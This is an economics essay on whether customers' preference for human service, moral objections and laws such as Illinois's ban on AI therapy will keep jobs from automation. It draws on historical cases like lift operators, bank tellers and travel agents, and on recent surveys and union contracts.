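Lifts that passengers could work themselves are older than the player piano. Gray (2023), in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, traces them to private houses and small blocks of flats in the 1890s. The early ones could answer only one call at a time, which made them useless in crowded office buildings. Gray writes that engineers at the lift company Otis finished one of the first automatic systems for managing traffic in 1925. Automatic doors followed in 1948 and the first modern operatorless lift in 1950, according to The Health Care Blog.

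Technical limits were a large part of why the job of lift operator survived from 1892, when lifts first had buttons, to 1950. Once machines could do the whole job in a large building, the number of operators fell quickly, from 97,000 in the 1950 census to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. A 1963 press report, reposted by Realtime1960s, quotes a union president who put the number in New York at 10,000, down from 35,000 in 1950.

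Some passengers did want an operator, but neither their fear nor a union campaign saved the job. The same report describes young women who refused to get into an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. In Chicago in 1953, a union local with 4,000 members campaigned against automatic lifts by appealing directly to office and apartment buildings, according to a news item in the Pessimists Archive.

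The women preferred having an operator because they wanted to be safe, and some newer buildings responded by installing television cameras. Their preference also had little effect because the building's owner, not the passengers, chose and paid the operator. An office worker who missed him could have acted on that only by finding a job in another building.

### Waiters

A tablet that lets diners order and pay at the table reached 125 branches of the restaurant chain Chili's in 2013. Ozimek concludes that machines have, in theory, been able to do a waiter's whole job for more than a decade. But a tablet can't carry hot plates, clear the table or mop up a spilled drink. At Olive Garden, another chain, diners can use the tablet and still have a waiter who greets them and checks on them. This suggests the tablet took over part of the job, and it is hard to tell how many diners would miss the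 waiter if something else brought the food.

American pay rules also make waiters cheap to employ. In many states an employer may pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour in cash if tips bring the total up to the minimum wage. A restaurant paying that rate saves only about $64 a week in wages by cutting 30 hours of a waiter's work, because customers' tips were covering the rest.

Ozimek cited an official forecast that the number of waiters would fall by 1 per cent over a decade. In *Waiters and Waitresses*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects a rise of 2 per cent, or 46,500 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, from a base of 2,284,400. Median pay is a modest $35,230 a year.

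The longer record is less encouraging, because the number of waiters per head has hardly changed in half a century, while Americans have become much richer and eat out far more. The 1970 census found 1.1 million waiters, or 541 per 100,000 people, and Ozimek's 1.9 million works out at about 559. The share of meals that Americans ate away from home rose from 16 per cent in the late 1970s to 29 per cent in 1995. Much of the extra eating must have been in places where customers queue at a counter and are willing to do without a waiter to get a quick, cheap meal.

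Expensive restaurants are better evidence for a human premium. They are less likely to use tablets, and some employ extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine. Ozimek once ate at a restaurant where two men only opened the front door and greeted customers by name. The restaurant could have installed an automatic door, so it must have thought that its customers valued the greeting. His other example, a bar near him where customers poured their own beer, is weaker. It closed after a few years, and he took this as a sign that bartenders provide something valuable, but plenty of bars with bartenders close too.

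### Cashiers

The cashier's job grew out of an earlier reduction in human contact. Shop assistants used to fetch goods from behind a counter and take the money themselves. When shops let customers pick things off the shelves, they needed fewer assistants and more people at the till, and the number of cashiers rose from 239,000 in 1950 to 492,000 in 1960. Shoppers had given up a more personal service, in which an assistant might know what they liked.

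Self-checkout has replaced surprisingly few cashiers, but there are several reasons for this besides customers liking them. Customers have to scan their own shopping, unpaid, and many would rather not. Staff still have to correct mistakes and check the age of anyone buying alcohol. Theft is also a problem, and in 2024 the discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of its shops largely for that reason.

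A shop may therefore keep its cashiers more because it distrusts its customers than because they want cashiers. The number of cashiers per person has fallen about 15 per cent since 2018, and O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* lists the occupation as one that will decline between 2025 and 2035.

### Bank tellers and travel agents

American banks began installing cash machines in 1969, yet the number of tellers rose from 253,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2008. Bessen explains the rise by growth in branches and in banking, not by customers' preference for human tellers. The machines cut the number of tellers an average city branch needed from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 per cent more of them in cities. These two changes nearly cancel out, because 100 branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people and 143 branches with 13 employ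 1,859. The rest of the explanation is growth in the number of branches elsewhere and in banking as a whole.

Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards, which the cash machine couldn't do. Banking by computer and phone eventually reduced their numbers by letting customers avoid the branch. Teller employment has fallen by about two-fifths since 2008. If customers had been going to the branch for the teller's company, phone apps would have replaced far fewer tellers.

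The number of travel agents fell sooner. Online booking sites appeared in 1996, and by the mid-2020s the number of agents was little more than half its 2000 level. Airlines also contributed to the decline by cutting the commission they paid agents on each ticket. They began capping it in 1995 and ended the basic commission in 2002, so agents had to charge their customers directly. Many customers then found they could book trips themselves.

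The travel agents who remain tend to sell cruises, group tours and complicated trips. Their customers may enjoy dealing with them, but they also get advice and someone to call when a flight is cancelled. Ozimek counts the 67,500 remaining agents as evidence that customers value the human touch, and some probably are. But the trade has also lost about 56,500 agents since 2000, which suggests that many customers only wanted a ticket.

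### Starbucks

Starbucks, Imas's main example, is a rarer case because it reversed course. In April 2025 its chief executive, Niccol, told investors that equipment had not made up for staff cuts in the company's coffee shops. Starbucks slowed its rollout of new machines and committed more than $500 million to extra staff hours over a year.

The amount comes to about $50,000 a year for each of the roughly 10,000 shops Starbucks runs itself in the United States. At about $30 an hour for pay and benefits, that covers 32 hours of work a week, slightly less than one full-time job per shop.

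Sales at American shops that had been open for at least a year fell by 2 per cent in the quarter to June 2025 compared with a year earlier, were flat in the next quarter and rose by 4 per cent in the quarter to December. The company's operating margin shrank over the same year, partly because of the cost of the extra staff.

At the same time, Starbucks also closed some shops, altered the menu, stopped charging extra for non-dairy milk, introduced software that sets the order in which baristas make drinks, and set a target of serving customers within four minutes. More staff make the service faster as well as friendlier, and a customer in a hurry would be just as pleased if a faster machine had shortened the queue. Starbucks could separate the two effects by giving some shops more baristas and others enough equipment to match their speed, then comparing sales. Until someone does this, the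 reversal mostly shows that the machines weren't good enough to replace the people the company had removed.

### Handmade clothes and furniture

Clothes are the clearest example of a premium that survived while most of the jobs disappeared. Some rich people still pay a tailor for a suit, but the number of tailors fell by about two-thirds between 1910 and 1970, and the number of dressmakers working outside factories fell by more than three-quarters, while the population more than doubled. The number of milliners, who make hats, fell from about 100,000 to 2,000, though changes in fashion contributed to that decline as well as factory production.

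Cabinetmaking seems to have survived better. The census counted 36,000 cabinetmakers in 1900 and 70,000 in 1970, a modest decline relative to the population. But many of them probably used power tools in workshops that produced furniture in quantity, so the job title alone doesn't show that customers were paying for handwork. Ozimek accepts that factories make the vast majority of furniture.

He also notes that nearly everything sold at a craft fair is available on Amazon, usually for less. People who buy at the fair are paying a human premium, and some makers earn a reasonable living from it. Such a preference can support fairly good pay without supporting many jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* gives median pay of $55,290 a year in May 2025, more than one and a half times what a waiter earns, and projects a 1 per cent fall in employment by 2035.

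Factory clothes displaced tailored ones because they were much cheaper, even though they were often worse. Suppose a tailored suit costs $2,000 and a factory suit $200. A customer who values the tailored suit at $600, three times the price of the factory suit, will still buy the factory suit. Only people to whom the extra $1,800 matters little keep buying from tailors, and there were never enough of them to support 205,000 tailors.

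### Chess after Deep Blue

Computers have played the whole game of chess better than people since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, yet chess between people has grown. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million members in December 2022.

Computers probably helped chess. Commentators use them to show casual viewers who is winning, and amateurs use them to find their mistakes. But the rules ban players from consulting one during a game. Cardiff Garcia, who hosts the podcast on which Ozimek appeared, points out that accusations of cheating this way cause scandals because spectators want to know that a person found the moves. Chess keeps its human players partly because of this ban, which few industries could adopt.

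Chess's popularity hasn't brought much more money to the top of the game. The 1990 world championship match between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov had a prize fund of $3 million. The 2024 match had $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. Some players now earn more from streaming their games online than from tournaments. No official statistics count professional players, but very few live mainly from prizes, and nearly all of the 100 million members play for fun.

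### Machines that couldn't talk

Apart from the chess computer and the automatic lift, most of these machines did not take over the conversational part of the job. A tablet can't recommend a dish to someone who dislikes garlic, and a cash machine can't explain a mortgage. When a job survived, it is often impossible to tell whether customers wanted a person or just a conversation, which only a person could provide at the time. AI can now hold that conversation, by voice or in writing.

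Someone planning a holiday with her elderly mother in 2005 might want a warm place with a beach her mother can reach without stairs. A booking site offers her only a list of hotels, so she rings a travel agent and is counted as a customer who chose a human. If an AI can ask the right questions and rebook her when the flight is cancelled, she may never ring the agent again. AI can also do the searching and form-filling that earlier machines left to customers, a nuisance that protected some jobs. For both reasons, the survival of waiters, tellers and travel agents until now probably overstates how many would survive on preference alone.

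Machines that couldn't speak replaced most telephone operators, even though the job consisted largely of talking. The Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators* (2020) quotes Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, who wrote in 1964 that no machine in the foreseeable future could completely handle calls such as emergency, credit-card and conference calls. She thought the decline in operators' relative importance might be nearly over. The census counted 420,000 operators in 1970, and only a few thousand are left. Telephone companies let callers dial directly and key in their card numbers, and cheap calls made it pointless to pay an operator to find a particular person first. Callers were used to speaking to operators but gave that up for a quicker connection.

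The record could also understate the preference. A passenger whose lift lost its operator in 1960 still dealt with a bank teller, a shop assistant and a bus driver on the same day. If machines did all of those jobs, she might pay more to deal with a person. No earlier wave of automation tested this, because the people it displaced mostly moved to other work, much of it serving customers.

The strongest cases are those in which a machine did everything customers needed and they still paid for a person with their own money. Live music is the largest such case here, with 200,000 musicians, or about one in every 800 American workers.

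Past automation was also slow. A building's owner had to replace the machinery in each lift shaft, and banks took decades to install cash machines and then close branches. A company that already serves its customers by phone or online can switch to AI by changing its software, so the preference for dealing with people, which kept tellers at work for forty years, might protect jobs there for much less time.

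## Objections of principle and laws that require a person

Few people thought it was wrong when bank customers gave up their tellers for quicker phone apps. Many more would object to a machine hearing confessions or bringing up children, even if it did so well. Better and cheaper machines should do less to weaken an objection of this kind than a preference. The objection also extends to what other people do. Someone who likes human barbers doesn't mind where her neighbour gets his hair cut, but someone who thinks no machine should pass a prison sentence will want a law requiring human judges for everyone.

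### The jobs Americans would keep for people

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much resistance to AI is of this kind. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, each of whom rated about ten occupations from a list of 940. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist people in the job or take over their core tasks, then answered again imagining an AI that outperformed people at those tasks and cost much less.

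According to HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a majority favoured automation in 30 per cent of the occupations with today's AI and in 58 per cent with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper. Support for using AI as an aid rose from 94 per cent to nearly 96 per cent between the two cases.

Friis and Riley call an objection performance-based if it fades as the technology improves and principle-based if it persists however good the technology becomes. To find principle-based objections, they asked people how far they agreed with seven statements about each occupation, for example that it should stay off limits to machines no matter how advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers into a "repugnance" score from 1 to 7 for each occupation, and counted an occupation as morally protected if its score exceeded the neutral midpoint of 4 by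 more than the margin of error. About 12 per cent of occupations, or roughly 113, met this test. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

| Strong objection | Score | Weak objection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
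| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Funeral directors and artists were also off limits. For about another 30 per cent of occupations, including bakers and nuclear reactor operators, most people didn't want automation even with better AI, but they didn't find the idea repugnant. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* adds that people are ready to automate some jobs that AI can't yet do, such as the cashier's.

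Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the general pattern is more reliable than the place of any one occupation. The study also counts occupations rather than workers, so administrative law judges, who settle disputes such as benefit claims, count as much as the country's 3.2 million cashiers. The 12 per cent of occupations could therefore make up a much larger or smaller share of jobs.

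The repugnance score probably mixes different objections. Athletes score almost as high as judges, but people can find a robot sprinter pointless without thinking it immoral. Susskind would call their objection an achievement reason. Another of the seven statements, which Downes and colleagues quote, is about feeling betrayed on learning that the job involved AI. People may agree with it because they dislike being deceived.

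A business can find customers even if the average person strongly objects to what it sells. If 70 per cent of parents would never leave a child with a machine, a company could still serve the other 30 per cent. It would fail only if those parents were too few or a law stopped it.

### People who say nothing would change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines Americans' views on AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people who opposed a use of AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. People who moralized one use tended to moralize the others, which suggests a general feeling about AI more than a separate judgment of each risk. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers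 also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found AI at least as moralized as vaccines and genetically modified food.

But few participants opposed AI outright in the first place. If 15 per cent of people oppose an AI companion and two-thirds of them say nothing would change their minds, these firm opponents make up 10 per cent of the public. Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the study, stressed that they are a minority when he introduced a later essay by his former student, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*

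People have nothing at stake when they give an answer like this. Some may also keep picturing an unsafe AI when the survey asks them to imagine a safe one. Another reason for caution is that participants in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) mostly explained their views by weighing benefits and drawbacks. Reasons that appealed to a rule were most common for an AI primary school teacher, but made up only 30 per cent even there, and 22 per cent for an AI lawyer.

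Some evidence suggests that the answers predict behaviour. Up to 573 days after the survey, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues gave some of the same people a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42 per cent less. This is a large difference after so long, but the experiment concerned people's own work, so it doesn't show whether they would turn down a cheaper AI nurse or lawyer as customers.

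Riley thinks hypothetical answers may understate resistance. He told HBS Working Knowledge that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". His survey didn't ask people about automating their own jobs, and someone who accepts the automation of file clerks may feel differently if her brother is a clerk who loses his job.

Some moral objections have faded while others have lasted. Many people in the nineteenth century thought it indecent to put a price on a life by insuring it, and many in the 1970s condemned in vitro fertilisation. Both practices are now ordinary in most rich countries. But almost every country still bans the sale of kidneys, decades after transplants became routine. The first two objections weakened as families saw the benefits. A kidney sale could also save a life, so the benefits alone don't explain which objections survive. But the legal ban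 on kidney sales has kept people from getting used to them.

### Why a judge might have to be human

Surveys can show that people object but not whether they have good reasons. Susskind gives three reasons why a person ought to do certain work, whatever customers prefer. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people, as rational beings, can make moral judgments. On this view, a machine could copy a moral judgment but wouldn't be making one. The second is responsibility. When a court jails an innocent man, someone should answer for it, and it is hard to see how a machine could. The third is solidarity, an idea Susskind takes from the philosopher John Tasioulas. A defendant who faces a human judge is judged by someone who shares his rational nature.

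These reasons apply more clearly to judges than to most doctors. A judge uses the power of the state on someone who can't refuse. A patient with a broken wrist wants it mended and can refuse treatment, so he has little reason to care about the moral standing of whoever reads the X-ray. The reasons are stronger when a doctor has to decide who gets the last bed in intensive care.

A survey in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) suggests that many people share the worry about being judged. Participants found it less acceptable for AI to make hiring decisions without human review than to serve as someone's main psychologist. Most job applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study chose an AI interviewer, but they knew a human recruiter would make the decision.

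People often add that a human can explain a decision. Susskind considers this a weak argument, because it concerns the quality of the result, and machines may soon give better explanations than people do. A doctor asked to justify a diagnosis may start with the textbook, but if pressed, she eventually appeals to instinct and experience.

A moral argument that gives some weight to results also weakens as machines improve. Suppose human judges convict three innocent people in every 100 trials and machines convict one. In a country with 10,000 trials a year, keeping human judges means convicting 200 more innocent people. Someone who values human judgment highly might accept this, but she would eventually have to change her mind if the machines kept improving or human judges turned out to be worse than she thought. Only someone who believes that results don't count can insist on a human judge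 in every case. Susskind thinks this view could in principle survive any amount of progress, but he expects progress to test the people who hold it.

A moral objection to replacing people with AI may save few jobs even if it succeeds, depending on the reason behind it. If the point is to have someone responsible, a judge could read a machine's draft ruling and sign it. A judge who spends four hours on each case decides 500 in a 2,000-hour working year. If checking a draft takes 24 minutes, she decides 5,000, and the courts need a tenth as many judges for the same number of cases. If the point is solidarity, she has to spend more time on each case, because a defendant who never meets the judge gets little solidarity from her.

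### Illinois and its therapists

Illinois was one of the first American states to reserve therapy for people. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, including online therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but if they record or transcribe sessions, they need the client's written consent to use it this way. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions alone, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act counts offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress as therapeutic communication, so it reserves for people something that AI did well in the experiments with comforting messages. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

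Illinois legislators passed the Act almost unanimously, partly because of news stories about chatbots giving people harmful advice, according to *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025). This objection is about performance, so it should disappear if a chatbot proves safe. But the Act has no exception for chatbots proven safe, so it restricts future products as well as current ones.

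The state also said it was protecting jobs. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from IDFPR, which licenses the state's professionals, lists "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among the law's benefits. The exemptions don't follow any obvious moral principle either. The lawyer Travis Gilly argues, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the Act's limits on using AI cover psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists, because its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. The Act also exempts religious counselling, although clergy came top of Friis and Riley's list.

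Companies reacted quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and told them the law left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, used to call its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" but now calls it a "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday.

General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap. In the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the law professor points out that the Act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist, but people can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. AEI, an American think tank, says it is unclear how the Act treats meditation apps or journals that track a user's mood.

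Such a ban might create little work. In the earlier example of a town where 1,000 people want support each week, 150 pay for a human therapist when there is no ban, enough to employ six. Suppose the ban removes every therapy app, and 60 people who preferred an app are able and willing to pay $120 for a person instead. The town then has work for about eight therapists. The other 790 people get no therapy, and many of them will talk to a general chatbot. If most of the 60 also turn to a chatbot, the ban creates hardly any work.

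Other states have copied the idea. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists bans in Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In California, state senator Steve Padilla proposed a bill that would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

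### The right to ask for a person

Other laws let the customer choose. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that stops large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as electricity, from relying only on automated systems. Customers can ask for a person, and companies must answer most calls within three minutes. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, requires member states to give customers a similar right when a firm uses tools such as chatbots. The EU's data protection law also lets people demand that a person review some important decisions made by software alone, such as refusing them a loan.

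A right to ask for a person creates far less work than a duty to provide one. If a company receives 100,000 calls a month and each agent can handle 1,000, a law requiring a person on every call would keep 100 agents in work. If callers only have the right to ask, and 20 per cent do, the company needs about 20 agents, plus a few spare to keep waiting times short. If the AI improves and only 5 per cent ask, it needs about five. A right to ask therefore can't preserve jobs after the preference has weakened, but it stops a company from ignoring customers who still want a person. Without that right, these customers might have no way to show their preference, because every company in the market could have removed its agents.

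The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, exams, credit and the courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

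Oversight requires a person to supervise the work, but not to do it. One recruiter could be responsible for software that ranks 10,000 applicants, and she may approve nearly everything it recommends. The AI Act requires overseers to know that people tend to rely too much on machines. An employer that wanted her to make a real judgment would have to give her enough time with each application, which would reduce the savings from the software.

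### Union contracts

Workers can win protection without persuading customers or legislators. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that barred Hollywood studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for most television series, from three for a short season to six for a season of 13 or more episodes. The staffing rule protects jobs more directly than the AI rules do, because a studio has to hire the writers even if AI makes each of them faster.

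Unlike viewers, who may care whether a person wrote the show, a company shipping goods doesn't care who unloads the container. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts still negotiated a contract, running until 2030, that bars fully automated port equipment. Their protection comes from being able to close the ports by striking, so it isn't evidence of a human premium.

Other contracts make automation more expensive without banning it. In 2023, casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year worked if technology eliminated their job. Replacing someone after ten years therefore costs the employer an extra $20,000, less than a year's wages. Such a clause helps workers who are replaced but is unlikely to save their jobs if a machine can do the work for much less.

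Contracts bind just the employers that sign them, and only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A studio that has agreed to minimum staffing also competes with people who make videos at home using AI.

### Whom a rule protects

A law that reserves a job for people may reflect what the public wants or what the people in the job want, and often both. One way to separate them is to ask whether a right to choose a person would satisfy the law's supporters. Patients who want a human therapist lose nothing if their neighbours use a chatbot, provided human therapists remain available and affordable. Someone who supports a ban on chatbot therapy must have another reason. She may think vulnerable people can't judge the risk, believe it is wrong for machines to treat anyone, or be a therapist worried about her income.

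New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars with petrol since 1949. The ban began as a safety measure, but drivers elsewhere in America have pumped their own for decades, so safety is no longer a convincing reason for it. Many residents seem to like having an attendant. If that were the only reason for the ban, stations could let drivers choose between an attendant and self-service.

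Friis and Riley found that the occupations people most want to protect tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many white and female workers. Laws that followed public opinion could therefore help these workers while leaving lower-paid ones exposed. This doesn't mean that the public wants to protect well-paid people as such. Childcare workers came second on the list despite their low pay, and a law that only reserved their work for people would not raise what parents can afford to pay them.

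### When the machine is cheaper, better or abroad

As AI becomes cheaper, customers gain more by avoiding the rule. A therapy client might not look for a chatbot to save $20 a week, but she may to save $120. Gerke doubts that a maximum fine of $10,000 is enough to deter companies, though some withdrew their apps from Illinois anyway. The state has a better chance of enforcing the rule against a licensed therapist, who could lose her livelihood, than against a general chatbot that millions of people already use for other things.

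Better AI weakens the case for laws that rest on safety. If trials showed that a chatbot prevented more suicides than the therapists people could get, protecting patients would be a reason to allow it. Legislators might still be slow to act, since therapists would notice losing work, while the patients who would have benefited might never know. Oregon, which also banned self-service petrol, didn't allow it throughout the state until 2023. A law based on moral principle should last longer, but only while enough voters think that results don't matter, or that they matter less than having a person do the work.

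Foreign competition matters most for services that people can buy online. A country that required human programmers would drive its software companies abroad, and its residents would still use apps that AI wrote elsewhere. Nurses can't give hands-on care over the internet, so a rule about hospital staffing is easier to enforce. Ports fall in between, because shippers can send some cargo through another country and move it by rail or road.

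In December 2025 President Trump warned American states not to regulate AI. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were regulating it anyway. If Congress overrode state laws on AI, the bans on AI therapy could disappear without any change in what patients want.

Courts and state schools are better protected from cheaper competitors than most private businesses are. A government can decide to employ human judges, pay for them out of taxes and forbid anyone else to pass sentence, so no rival court can take its cases by charging less. But those judges may still have to compete with hospitals and pensions for tax money.
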